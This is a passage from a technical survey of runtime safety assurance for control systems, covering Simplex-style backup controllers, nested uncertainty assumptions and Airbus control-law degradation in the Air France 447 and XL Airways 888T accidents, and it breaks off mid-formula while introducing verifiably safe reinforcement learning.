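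In the scalar plant with a = 0.5 and x = 1.5, one safe plan is to apply full opposing input for 2.77 time units, bringing the state to zero, and then apply no input. If a is really 0.6, the state is still recoverable because 1.5 is below 1/a, which is about 1.67, and a backup that kept pushing until it measured zero would succeed. The stored plan stops pushing when x is still about 0.79, and the state then drifts past 2.5 after another 1.9 time units. The decision module would normally have accepted a better plan by then, so this failure occurs only if both controllers keep producing bad plans. The check can allow for disturbances, but then no fixed list of inputs keeps an unstable plant safe forever. The method is better suited to machines that can park, land or fly in circles.

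Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16 aircraft with collision-avoidance neural networks as the backup controller. The aircraft were required to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, but with the checks added, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft and the checks, it was 1,500.5 feet. The checks used the same equations as the simulation, so their predictions were nearly exact. On real aircraft, a prediction error of one foot could have broken the requirement in the fifteen-aircraft case.

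The method can also include a range of modeling errors in the simulation. For seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues added a disturbance of up to 0.02 to every position and velocity coordinate at each step, and computed all the states the robots might reach in about 2 milliseconds. This range is the uncertainty set, which someone still has to choose, and the check covers errors within it.

### Giving control back to a retrained primary controller

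In the original Simplex design, the primary controller stays off after a switch to the backup until a person turns it on again. The *Neural Simplex Architecture* of Phan and colleagues instead retrains the primary controller, a neural network, while the backup controls the plant, and then returns control to the network. During retraining, the network continues to output commands, but the plant never receives them. The system simulates what each command would have done and penalizes those that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set.

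This worked well in simulation. The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the backup intervened in 456 of these runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues also ran the network without its backup from 1,000 starting positions, before and after retraining. The number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which the rover reached its target rose from 865 to 970.

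The plant model now has three uses. It predicts whether the next command is recoverable, generates the training data, and in some of the case studies determines when the network may resume control, by simulating the network and the plant together for multiple steps. If the model is wrong, all three can be wrong in the same direction. In the scalar plant with an assumed a of 0.5, the simulation would treat x = 1.5 as recoverable, so the network would receive no penalty for going there and the decision module would allow it.

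The risk also appears in another of their case studies, an artificial pancreas that delivers insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Its backup turns the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, noting that poor controllers can arise when the model's parameters don't match the real patient's. Retraining reduced the number of test runs with an unrecoverable dose from all 1,000 to zero. But they used the same patient model to determine which doses were recoverable. If a patient reacted more strongly to insulin than the model predicted, turning off the pump at the predicted limit could be too late. They leave such deviations to future work, for which they propose using techniques from L1Simplex, the predecessor of RSimplex.

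### Several backups on a real robot

A Simplex system can have more than one backup controller. RSimplex, for instance, can combine the envelopes of several robust controllers and activate one whose envelope contains the current state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 meter of its path. The robot uses two versions of a path-following controller. One recovers from a larger set of states, and the other drives faster and usually recovers sooner.

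For each backup controller, the possible position and heading errors were divided into small cells, and the path's curvature into narrow ranges. An offline calculation followed every cell forward in time and kept those from which the robot would return to the path without straying more than 1 meter from it. During operation, the decision module estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the cells that are safe for every curvature in the estimated range. This lets the primary controller stay in control over a wider range of errors than a single set of cells for all curvatures would.

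The offline calculation uses a plant model that describes the robot's motion by geometry alone, without wheel slip, actuator delay or limits on acceleration. Adding backups doesn't change this model, because both recoverable sets come from the same equations. Switching among several dynamics models is a different technique, covered later.

When the simulated robot obeyed these equations exactly, predicting one control period of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough. In four sets of 1,000 runs with an injected steering fault, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 meters. Jäger and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the real robot. They tried several prediction horizons, where a longer horizon makes the decision module intervene earlier. The largest deviations on circular paths were:

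| Periods predicted ahead | Simulator with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The simulator results are for one backup at a time. On the real robot, each backup alone also kept the deviation within 1 meter with a horizon of ten periods, and the violations occurred when the system could use both. Only a horizon of fifteen periods was safe in every configuration. In a final test on an urban track, with a neural network as the primary controller and a horizon of twelve periods, the deviation stayed below 0.42 meters in all three runs.

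The scalar plant shows why a longer horizon helps. Suppose the decision module predicts with a = 0.5 every 0.1 time units, the true a is 1, and a faulty primary controller pushes the state outward at full strength. With a horizon of one period, the module leaves the primary in control up to x = 1.80, outside the true recoverable set of |x| < 1. With a horizon of eight periods, it intervenes above 0.68, and the backup takes over before the state reaches 0.86.

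But the horizon needed depends on both the true plant and the fault. If a were 2, the recoverable set would be |x| < 0.5 and eight periods would be too few. If the primary controller sent zero input instead of pushing outward, the prediction would be milder, and even with eight periods the module would not intervene until x = 1.34, which is too late for a = 1. Jäger and colleagues found their horizon by testing the robot with particular faults, so it is not guaranteed to be long enough for others. They suggest including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the offline calculation, which would replace the tuned horizon with a certified bound for a more detailed model.

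## Nested assumptions, each weaker than the last

RSimplex uses one enlarged uncertainty set to account for failures, so its safety envelope must hold for the worst failure in that set. An engineer can instead define several uncertainty sets, each containing the one before, and prove a guarantee for each. When measurements refute the smallest set, the system switches to the guarantee for the next one, much as the control laws of some airliners drop protections in stages. But the next guarantee may not cover the plant's current state.

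### Why the recoverable set shrinks

The uncertainty sets D₁, D₂, … are nested from smallest to largest, and each Dᵢ has a recoverable set Rᵢ. A state belongs to R₂ if some controller keeps a plant starting there safe for every member of D₂. D₂ contains D₁, so the same controller works for every member of D₁, and the state also belongs to R₁. R₂ therefore lies inside R₁, R₃ inside R₂, and so on.

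Two neighboring recoverable sets can be equal. In the scalar plant, extending the range of a from 0.3–0.5 to 0.1–0.5 adds only plants that are easier to control, so the recoverable set stays the same. Fisac and colleagues prove a related result that compares the disturbances only at the edge of a region. If a controller can hold the plant inside the region against one set of disturbances, it can also do so against any set that is no larger at the edge, whatever the disturbances in the interior. This is because the plant moves continuously and would have to cross the edge to leave.

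A weaker guarantee therefore helps only if the state already lies in its recoverable set when the stronger one fails. Suppose the engineer of the scalar plant has proved guarantees for a up to 0.5, 1 and 2, which cover |x| < 2, |x| < 1 and |x| < 0.5. The guarantees that remain after an alarm depend on what the measurements refute and on where the plant is:

| State at the alarm | If a must be above 0.5 | If a must be above 1 |
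|---|---|---|
| x = 0.4 | a ≤ 1 and a ≤ 2 | a ≤ 2 |
| x = 0.8 | a ≤ 1 | none |
| x = 1.5 | none | none |

In this plant, the fallback is full opposing input under all three guarantees, so moving down the sequence changes only what the engineer can claim. In other plants, the command changes too. For example, if the wider set includes a motor wired backwards, the fallback has to test which way the input acts before applying a large one.

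### What it costs to stay in the smaller sets

To keep the second guarantee available, the safety filter has to keep the primary controller within |x| < 1 even while the plant is healthy. This leaves half of the range that the first guarantee allows, and keeping the third guarantee available leaves a quarter. The loss grows quickly with the number of state variables. A machine with six independent coordinates of this kind would keep 1/64 of its original operating region for the second guarantee and 1/4,096 for the third.

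Detection takes time, which reduces the range further. If the alarm comes 0.2 time units after a rises to 1, and the primary controller is pushing outward at full strength, the plant must start below x = 0.64 to still be inside |x| < 1 when the fallback takes over. If a rises to 2 and the fallback has to meet the third guarantee, the plant must start below 0.17.

Keeping x close to zero also makes the fault harder to detect, because the drift a·x is small there. With a sensor error of up to 0.1, a plant with a = 1 is certain to contradict the assumption a ≤ 0.5 only when |x| is above 0.4. Below that, an undetected fault does no immediate harm because the plant is still recoverable, but the filter must enforce its limit without waiting for an alarm.

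An engineer may decide that the third guarantee isn't worth the lost range, or may let the primary controller leave |x| < 1 occasionally. If the state is outside that set 5% of the time and faults occur at random moments, the plant will have no guarantee after 5% of the faults that raise a to 1. The true share could be higher because demanding maneuvers may both push the state outward and cause the faults.

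### Confidence in a disturbance bound

Fisac and colleagues use one uncertainty set at a time and calculate how much to trust it. They treat everything the model leaves out as an unknown disturbance d(x), and the uncertainty set gives a range for d at each state. In most of their work, they compute this range with a Gaussian process, which estimates a function from noisy measurements and gives a standard deviation at every point. They choose the range that contains d(x) with 95% probability.

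They use this range to compute a safety function V(x), which gives the safety value mentioned earlier. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest constraint, negative if the plant has violated it. V(x) is the lowest value that l will reach if the controller acts as well as possible against the worst disturbance in the range. The computed safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. The safe controller applies the input that makes V rise fastest, or fall slowest, under the worst disturbance in the range.

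Suppose a quadrotor at full thrust can accelerate upward at 5 m/s². It is 1.5 m above the floor and falling at 3 m/s, well below any ceiling. With no disturbance, it can stop within 0.9 m, so V is 0.6 m. If the disturbance can be as large as 1.5 m/s², the quadrotor may need 1.29 m, and V drops to 0.21 m. With a bound of 2 m/s², it may need the full 1.5 m, which puts the same state on the edge of the safe set.

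As described earlier, the safe controller keeps the plant inside any contour of V, at zero or above, along which the disturbance bound is correct. The global confidence γ(x) is the probability, given all the measurements so far, that at least one such contour exists between V = 0 and the plant's current value of V. The switching rule is:

- The learned controller acts while V(x) > 0 and γ(x) > γ₀, where γ₀ is a threshold that the designer chooses.
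- Otherwise the safe controller acts, until both conditions hold again.

If the safe controller takes over when γ equals γ₀, it keeps the plant safe from then on with probability at least γ₀, provided that the Gaussian process describes the disturbance properly. γ is hard to compute because the bound has to be correct at every point on a contour, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. Fisac and colleagues therefore propose checking one contour at a time and using the best result, which gives a lower estimate of γ.

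For their flights, they replaced γ in the switching rule with the local confidence λ(x), which takes less computation. This is the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within its range. It starts at 0.95 when the range is new. If later measurements shift the estimate of d by one standard deviation and the standard deviation stays the same, λ falls to 0.83. A shift of two standard deviations reduces it to 0.48.

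### What the override can still promise

The safe controller that takes over when confidence falls still comes from the doubted model, with the same V and the same disturbance range. The local guarantee is that, with probability at least λ(x), V will not fall, and it covers only the current state. The disturbance range may also be wrong at the states the plant reaches next, and V itself is a margin calculated from that range.

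The guarantee is also weakest when the evidence against the model is strongest. If λ drifts down slowly, the override starts near the threshold λ₀ and the guarantee holds with about that probability. But if a sudden change moves the estimate by five standard deviations, λ drops to about 0.001 and the guarantee provides almost no assurance. The safe action may still be the right one. In the quadrotor example, full thrust is the best response to a fall under almost any vertical disturbance, so an error in the model affects when to apply it much more than whether to apply it. If the actual downward disturbance were 3 m/s², the quadrotor would need 2.25 m to stop, so applying full thrust at 1.5 m would be too late.

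The probabilities also depend on the statistical model. Fisac and colleagues hold the settings of the Gaussian process fixed between updates of the safety function, so a surprising measurement moves the estimate without increasing the standard deviation. They suggest giving recent data more weight if conditions change slowly, but after a sudden failure most of the data would still describe the healthy plant.

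### The quadrotor experiments

The first experiment, with the untrained policy described earlier, used a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² and no check on the model. The second started with the same bound, then replaced it with learned ones. After 10 seconds of flight, the system fitted a Gaussian process to its few measurements and computed a new safe set, which took about 2 seconds and proved too permissive. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new range, confidence in the model fell, and the safe controller intervened several times to keep the vehicle away from the ground. A third set, computed from the first 20 seconds of data, was larger than the original but smaller than the second. The vehicle then followed its path, and low confidence triggered no further interventions.

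Here the system had moved from a weak assumption to a stronger one, and the stronger one had become doubtful. A nested design would have gone back to the guarantee for ±1.5 m/s², a bound the measurements had not contradicted. This fallback would have been sound only while the vehicle was still inside the original safe set, which it eventually left.

The third experiment, the fan test described earlier, used a lighter quadrotor and a wider bound of ±2 m/s², which easily covered the model's normal errors. The experimenters switched on the fan about 45 seconds into the flight. The sideways wind made the stabilizing controllers work harder, which disturbed the vertical motion in a way the bound did not cover. Only the vehicle with the confidence check avoided the ground, and its safe controller took over again when the planned path returned to the wind. The results show only one flight with the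 check and one without.

### Controllers built from logical specifications

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs a controller from a logical specification. The specification usually has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees." *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out that such a statement is true whenever the assumptions are false. Its example is an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When the 101st plane arrives, a system that stopped serving every plane would still meet its specification. Nothing in the specification rules out such a system, and the synthesis program might even produce one if that made the controller smaller.

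One remedy is to build a controller that tolerates a limited number of violations. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Ehlers and Topcu for building k-resilient controllers. Such a controller satisfies its guarantees as long as no more than k violations of the safety assumptions occur between periods without violations that are long enough for it to recover. If the controller can tolerate violations of one assumption or of another but not of both, the method lists the best combinations for the designer to choose from.

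Like the filtered primary controller in the scalar plant, a k-resilient controller limits its normal behavior so that it stays in states where it can survive more violations. Bloem and colleagues contrast this with adding recovery steps to a finished controller, which helps only where the normal behavior happens to have kept recovery possible. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) gives an example in which making a controller more resilient to unmodeled disturbances reduces how well it meets its specification.

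Multi-tier control, which D'Ippolito and colleagues proposed in 2014, is closer to a nested sequence of guarantees. The designer writes several models of the environment, with stronger assumptions and more ambitious goals in the higher tiers, and synthesizes a controller for each. The controllers run together, and if the environment breaks a higher tier's assumptions, the system falls back to a lower tier's goals. It can resume the higher goals once those assumptions hold again. For this to work, the higher controller must never enter a state from which the lower one cannot meet its goals.

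Robust temporal logic builds the degradation into the meaning of the specification. It distinguishes five degrees of satisfaction for a condition that should always hold: it always holds, it fails only finitely often, it holds infinitely often, it holds at least once, or it never holds. A specification is fully satisfied only if the guarantee reaches at least the same degree as the assumption. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, build controllers that also aim for a higher degree when an environment less hostile than the worst case allows it. Their notion of robustness requires violations of the guarantee to be at most proportional to deviations from the assumption. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) has a similar goal, which is to recover from a temporary violation with as few errors as possible.

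These measures suit a bus controller or a scheduler better than a vehicle. A guarantee that can fail finitely many times can still fail once, and one collision can destroy the vehicle. Resilience to k violations also assumes that the environment returns to normal. This may happen after a glitch on a wire, but not after a plant's parameter a has risen from 0.5 to 1.

There is usually more than one way to weaken a refuted assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. It must eventually grant every request, never grant two at once, and grant nothing while it is inactive. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, but it is then observed to be inactive. An earlier repair method removed both this assumption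 and the rule against grants during inactivity. The paper shows that it is enough to assume the arbiter always becomes active again, because it can then wait and still meet all the original guarantees. The paper's method also preserved every guarantee in the other case studies, five in all.

The new assumption is consistent with the evidence, but mostly because no finite record could refute it. However long the arbiter has been inactive, it might still become active later. The guarantee is therefore also weak, and sets no deadline for granting a request. Guaranteeing eventual recovery would not be enough for a plant that must not cross a boundary.

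A robot can also respond by adding skills. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) presents a framework that detects a violated assumption during a task, relaxes it, and suggests new skills that would make the task achievable again. A new skill can enlarge a recoverable set that the weaker assumption has reduced, but someone has to implement the skill first, so this approach is more useful for a robot that can safely wait.

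### A list of fallbacks that starts with a stop

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, combine a learned model with an ordered list of fallbacks. The learned model ranks possible actions by their expected progress and risk. A fixed check, with no learned parts, then rejects any action that fails one of eight conditions, such as avoiding obstacles and staying within joint limits. If it rejects them all, the robot works through the list:

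1. Stop, using a braking maneuver that engineers have certified offline.
2. Reverse along the recent path to the last state that had an acceptable action.
3. Search again among more candidate actions.
4. Ask a human operator to take over.

One of the eight conditions is that the robot must still be able to brake safely after each action. This keeps it in the first fallback's recoverable set, as the central result about nested sets requires. In simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 episodes per configuration, the collision rate was 18% for the robot's original policy, 4% with the fixed check, and 3% with both the check and the learned ranking. The check alone raised the share of episodes in which the robot got stuck from 12% to 17%, and adding the ranking lowered it to 9%.

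Zhong and colleagues say the stop is always available if the robot's geometric and motion model is conservative. Their example of a case outside the guarantee is an unmodeled payload that changes the stopping distance. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s and its model assumes braking at 2 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 0.25 m. A load that halves the deceleration doubles this distance to 0.5 m, but the check would still let the robot get within 0.3 m of a wall before braking.

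The later fallbacks assume at least as much about the robot as the earlier ones. Reversing and searching again rely on the same description of its body and brakes, and only the human operator might know something the model leaves out. The list is therefore an order of actions, under one uncertainty set, for when no candidate passes the check. To make the design nested, engineers could certify a second stop for heavier loads and keep the robot slow enough for that stop to remain available.

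### A library that combines safe sets

*Policy Library CBF*, the source of the earlier braking and swerving example, enlarges the recoverable set by keeping several fallback policies. At each step, the method simulates every policy for a few seconds under the current model and records the smallest margin along each path. A state counts as safe over that period if at least one policy's smallest margin is zero or above. The safe set is the union of the policies' individual sets, so adding a policy can never make it smaller.

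Among the policies that pass, the method selects the one that leaves the widest range of inputs available. It then changes the primary controller's command as little as that policy's safety condition allows. If no policy passes, the system follows the one with the largest margin, but without a guarantee.

The most relevant test simulated a car traveling at 10 m/s that reached a patch of black ice with obstacles on it. The friction coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.25, which invalidated the previously verified braking maneuver. A library containing braking, two lane changes and the normal controller had no failures in 100 trials, while methods with a single fallback failed in 14% to 82% of trials, depending on the method and the maneuver. The rule for choosing among policies also mattered, since a version with the same library that selected the smallest immediate change to the primary controller's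 command failed in 34% of trials. In a separate simulation of a quadrotor in a warehouse, increasing the number of escape directions from 4 to 64 reduced failures from 8% to zero.

The car received the new friction estimate as soon as it drove onto the ice, and every policy's simulation then used it. The test therefore shows the value of having several maneuvers once the model has been corrected, but not what happens while the model is still wrong. An ordinary fallback policy is guaranteed safe only for the simulated period, and only if the system carries it out. A guarantee for all later time requires certified backup policies and unchanging dynamics and constraints.

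Combining the safe sets of a library of controllers can restore some of the states that a weaker assumption removes, but it can't restore a state from which every controller fails. In the scalar plant, a library adds no states, because full opposing input already recovers the system from every state where recovery is possible.

When an engineer uses a library under a wider uncertainty set, the guarantee also requires a single policy that passes under every member of that set. For example, suppose the plant whose motor may be wired backwards is at x = 1/a, and the library contains full input in each direction. Checking each wiring separately would find a safe policy both times, even though, as shown earlier, the state is not recoverable while the wiring is unknown.

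## Aircraft control laws that give up protections step by step

Airbus airliners have a descending sequence of control laws, the rules their computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces. When the data that one law needs may be unreliable, the computers switch to another that needs less. This sequence drops the guarantee and relies on the pilot to keep the aircraft safe, whereas a nested design would still provide a guarantee under the weaker assumption, but for fewer states.

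### Normal, alternate and direct law

The most important guarantee concerns stalling. A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle, the air no longer follows the wing's surface and lift falls. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, describes how the Airbus A330 handles this:

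| Control law | What the stick commands | Defense against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor (lift relative to weight) and roll rate | Computers hold the angle of attack below the stall, even with the stick fully back |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor and roll rate | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor, and the positions of the surfaces that roll the aircraft | Warning only |
| Direct | The positions of all these surfaces | Warning only |

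Normal law limits speed, load factor, and pitch and bank angles. Alternate law keeps some of these limits and direct law keeps none. An abnormal-attitude law takes over in extreme positions, such as a bank of more than 125 degrees.

The protections need reliable airspeed and angle-of-attack data, and the aircraft measures airspeed with three independent systems. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three values. If one value differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2.

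They also switch if the airspeed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This rule is an invalidation test, because a real drop that fast would require a deceleration of more than 1.5 g, and faulty measurements are a much more likely explanation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the smaller A320 switches to alternate law when two air data computers fail and can switch to direct law when all three fail.

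The stall warning that replaces the protection depends partly on the same data. It sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that varies with the Mach number, which the computers calculate from the same pressure measurements as the airspeed. A fault in those measurements can therefore both remove the protection and distort the warning. Even without a fault, an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold.

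The last fallback is the crew. Under the safety model BEA describes, one pilot is expected to take manual control while the other monitors the flight path, and together they are expected to identify the fault and apply a memorized procedure. If the aircraft approaches a stall, they should react within a few seconds. The safety model depends on pilots keeping this skill, even though most meet the situation only a few times after their initial training.

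### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes whose pressure readings give the airspeed. BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

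| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the controls change to alternate 2. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, and again three seconds later |
| 2:10:16 | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds, then mentions alternate law |
| 2:10:36 | The left airspeed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
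| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and continues to pull up |
| About 2:11:06 | All three airspeed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The aircraft was in a recoverable state when the autopilot disconnected. When BEA simulated the next 50 seconds or so without any input from the pilot flying, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The crew therefore needed to keep the wings level and do very little else until the probes cleared. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

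The left airspeed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end, but by then the lack of airspeed data was no longer the main problem. The pilots had working speed displays and did not realize that they were stalling.

BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood what alternate law meant, and may have shared the common belief that the aircraft could not stall. No message on the displays identified the airspeed as unreliable, and the screen listing the failures gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, disappeared and reappeared several times. Just before the continuous stall warning, it was directing the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The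 pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, since he later reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

The stall warning was also misleading. It switches off when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the angle-of-attack sensors are unreliable without enough airflow and could cause false alarms. On Flight 447, it stopped after 54 seconds, when the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the stall was far worse than when the warning began. About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, but this made the airspeeds valid again and restarted the warning.

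BEA examined 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise. In all of them, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stayed within its flight limits. BEA found no sign in the records that any crew had applied the memorized procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilots had mostly held their normal cruise attitude or descended. Nine of the flights had stall warnings, and in interviews and reports on similar events, many crews said the warning had seemed inconsistent with the situation.

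These cases are therefore weak evidence for the safety model. They show that crews often kept control, but not that crews would diagnose the fault and follow the procedure. Thirteen successes are also too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. If one crew in ten lost control after such a fault, there would still be a 25% chance of 13 successes in a row.

### XL Airways Germany 888T

Six months earlier, an A320 had lost its stall protection while still in normal law and crashed off the south coast of France, killing all seven people on board. The flight was a check of the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand (BEA, *Information Sheet I*).

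Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze at about 32,000 feet. James Albright, who reproduces BEA's findings with comments, gives the stuck readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal for cruise. The third sensor still worked, but the protections relied on the two that agreed. In *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2015), a thread on a pilots' forum, one contributor objected that the system could reject the third sensor without giving the crew a fault message. Comparing sensors can't reveal a fault that most of them share, so there was no alarm and no change of control law.

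The crew then set out to test the protection that had failed. In this check, the pilot slows the aircraft until the computers intervene to prevent a stall. Airbus's manual specified an altitude of 14,000 feet, and the check program listed minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight. The crew had to improvise after an air traffic controller refused the maneuvers they requested, and they began the check at about 4,000 feet without reviewing those speeds.

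At 15:44:30 UTC, the aircraft was level at 3,000 feet and flying at 136 knots. As it slowed, the automatic trim system adjusted the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that balances the aircraft in pitch. In 35 seconds the stabilizer moved from 4.4 degrees nose-up to its limit of 11.2 degrees. A working protection would have stopped the trim from moving this far and kept the aircraft from slowing below 107 knots, but the speed continued to fall.

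At 15:45:05, with the speed at 99 knots, the third sensor triggered the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, as pilots learn to do near a stall. The aircraft rolled from side to side at a high angle of attack, which made the measured airspeeds diverge. The computers rejected all three sources of air data and, at 15:45:15, switched to direct law. According to the forum thread, this switch depended on the aircraft being configured for landing.

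Direct law has no automatic trim, so the stabilizer stayed at its limit. The display showed a message to use manual pitch trim, but no one in the crew responded. Five seconds after the switch, the aircraft seemed to be recovering, with its wings almost level and its speed up to 138 knots. But the higher speed strengthened the stabilizer's nose-up effect, and the engines' thrust added to it. Even with the stick fully forward, the captain could not stop the nose from rising to 57 degrees, and the speed dropped below 40 knots. The control law changed again, to the one for abnormal attitudes, which also lacks automatic trim. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

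According to the accident archive BAAA, the contributing factors BEA identified include the crew's failure to notice the stabilizer's position, turn the trim wheel or reduce thrust. The stabilizer acted like the steady push in the scalar plant, which reduced the set of states from which full opposing input could bring the system back. Here the pilot could have removed the push, but only after noticing it.

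### What the pilot takes over

A design that uses a pilot as its last fallback assumes that the pilot has an adequate model of the degraded aircraft and that the switch to pilot control leaves the aircraft in a state from which they can recover.

On Flight 447, the pilots stopped understanding the situation before the aircraft became hard to recover. Their inputs took it from steady cruise to a stall in less than a minute. BEA judged that, by about 2:12, only "an extremely purposeful crew with a good comprehension of the situation" might have regained control. The states a pilot can recover from therefore depend on what the pilot knows and how quickly the pilot acts, as well as on the aircraft. The two copilots had practiced for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise did not include the many failure messages they saw in flight.

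On Flight 888T, the crew expected normal law to protect them, and the system had given them no clear reason to doubt it. The aircraft switched to direct law ten seconds after the stall warning, at about 2,600 feet and with the stabilizer already at its limit. The loss of control had caused the switch, because the rolling made the airspeed readings disagree. The standard recovery technique was no longer enough. Trimming manually and reducing thrust might have worked, but the pilots would have had only seconds to realize this.

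The switching logic in both aircraft tested the sensor data but not whether a pilot could recover from the current state. This is hard to avoid, because computers that have lost their data can't delay the switch until the aircraft is in a better position, so any extra margin has to exist before the switch. 888T had much less of that margin because its check took place 10,000 feet or more below the specified altitude.

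Switching to a weaker control law is sometimes the remedy when a protection acts on false data. In 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on an Airbus A321 climbing over Spain. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* gives their false reading as 4.5 degrees, just above the protection's limit of 4.2 degrees at Mach 0.675. The computers therefore pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The German investigation authority BFU reports that the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute when the captain pulled the stick fully back. To stay level afterward, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back.

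According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the system had already rejected one air data unit, so when the crew turned off another, too few remained for normal law. The aircraft went into alternate law, which ended the false protection. Giving up the protection was right because its assumption was false, and the aircraft was still high enough for the crew to find the solution. It landed safely in Munich.

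### Recommendations and changes

During the investigation of 888T, BEA recommended tighter rules for flights without paying passengers. AIN's *French Accident Investigators Find Hole in EU Regs* (2009) reports that BEA wanted operators to describe such flights in their manuals, and either obtain authorization for each one or declare it. After the final report in 2010, the Flight Safety Foundation described two recommendations that address the pilot's role more directly. BEA asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to study how to improve either the warnings crews receive when control laws change or their training in recognizing these changes and their consequences. It also asked for better training in controlling pitch near a stall.

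The investigation of Flight 447 produced 41 recommendations, on subjects including pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit design and certification. The magazine Flying emphasized those on initial and recurrent training. BEA's final report also lists changes made since the accident, including new crew training and aircraft equipment changes at Air France and new certification measures at EASA.

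The angle-of-attack problem led to changes in the aircraft. In December 2014, Airbus warned all operators of the A320 family that two or three sensors blocked at the same angle could wrongly activate the protection. EASA's *Navigation* directive, first issued in 2015, covered replacing angle-of-attack sensors. A later rule published by the US Department of Transportation cited reports of multiple blocked sensors and required new software or upgraded units for the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. Better sensors make a false reading less likely, and better software can limit its effects. But if the computers still have to hand over control, the pilot needs to know which protections are gone and how the aircraft is trimmed.

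## Switching among several candidate models

The control laws of an Airbus differ in the sensor data they need. An engineer can also prepare controllers that each assume a different candidate model of the dynamics, such as one for the healthy plant, one for a motor wired backwards and one for an iced-up wing. As measurements arrive, the system discards the models they contradict and acts on the rest. A nested design falls back on weaker assumptions when one is refuted, which shrinks the recoverable set. With candidate models, the system can also learn from the data what has changed, so the recoverable set may grow again.

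While several models remain, the system can either act on the one that fits best or take only actions that are safe under all of them. The difference matters in the plant whose wiring is unknown, dx/dt = a·x + s·u, with a = 1 and |u| ≤ 1. If the state is 0.85 and the input is −0.05, dx/dt is 0.80 when s = +1 and 0.90 when s = −1. The sensor measures dx/dt to within 0.1 and reads 0.84. Both models are consistent with this reading, but s = +1 fits slightly better.

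A controller that uses only the best-fitting model applies u = −1. If s is −1, the state passes 1 within 0.08 time units, before the next measurement is available, and no input can bring it back. A controller that must be safe under both models can apply u = −0.11 instead. The state then stays below 0.96 under either model, and the next measurement shows which one is right. If s is +1, the smaller input lets the state rise to about 0.93, whereas u = −1 would have lowered it to about 0.83.

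### Proofs for every candidate

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, built a reinforcement learning method on the cautious rule. Each of their candidate models is a formula in differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about machines that combine software decisions with continuous motion:

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

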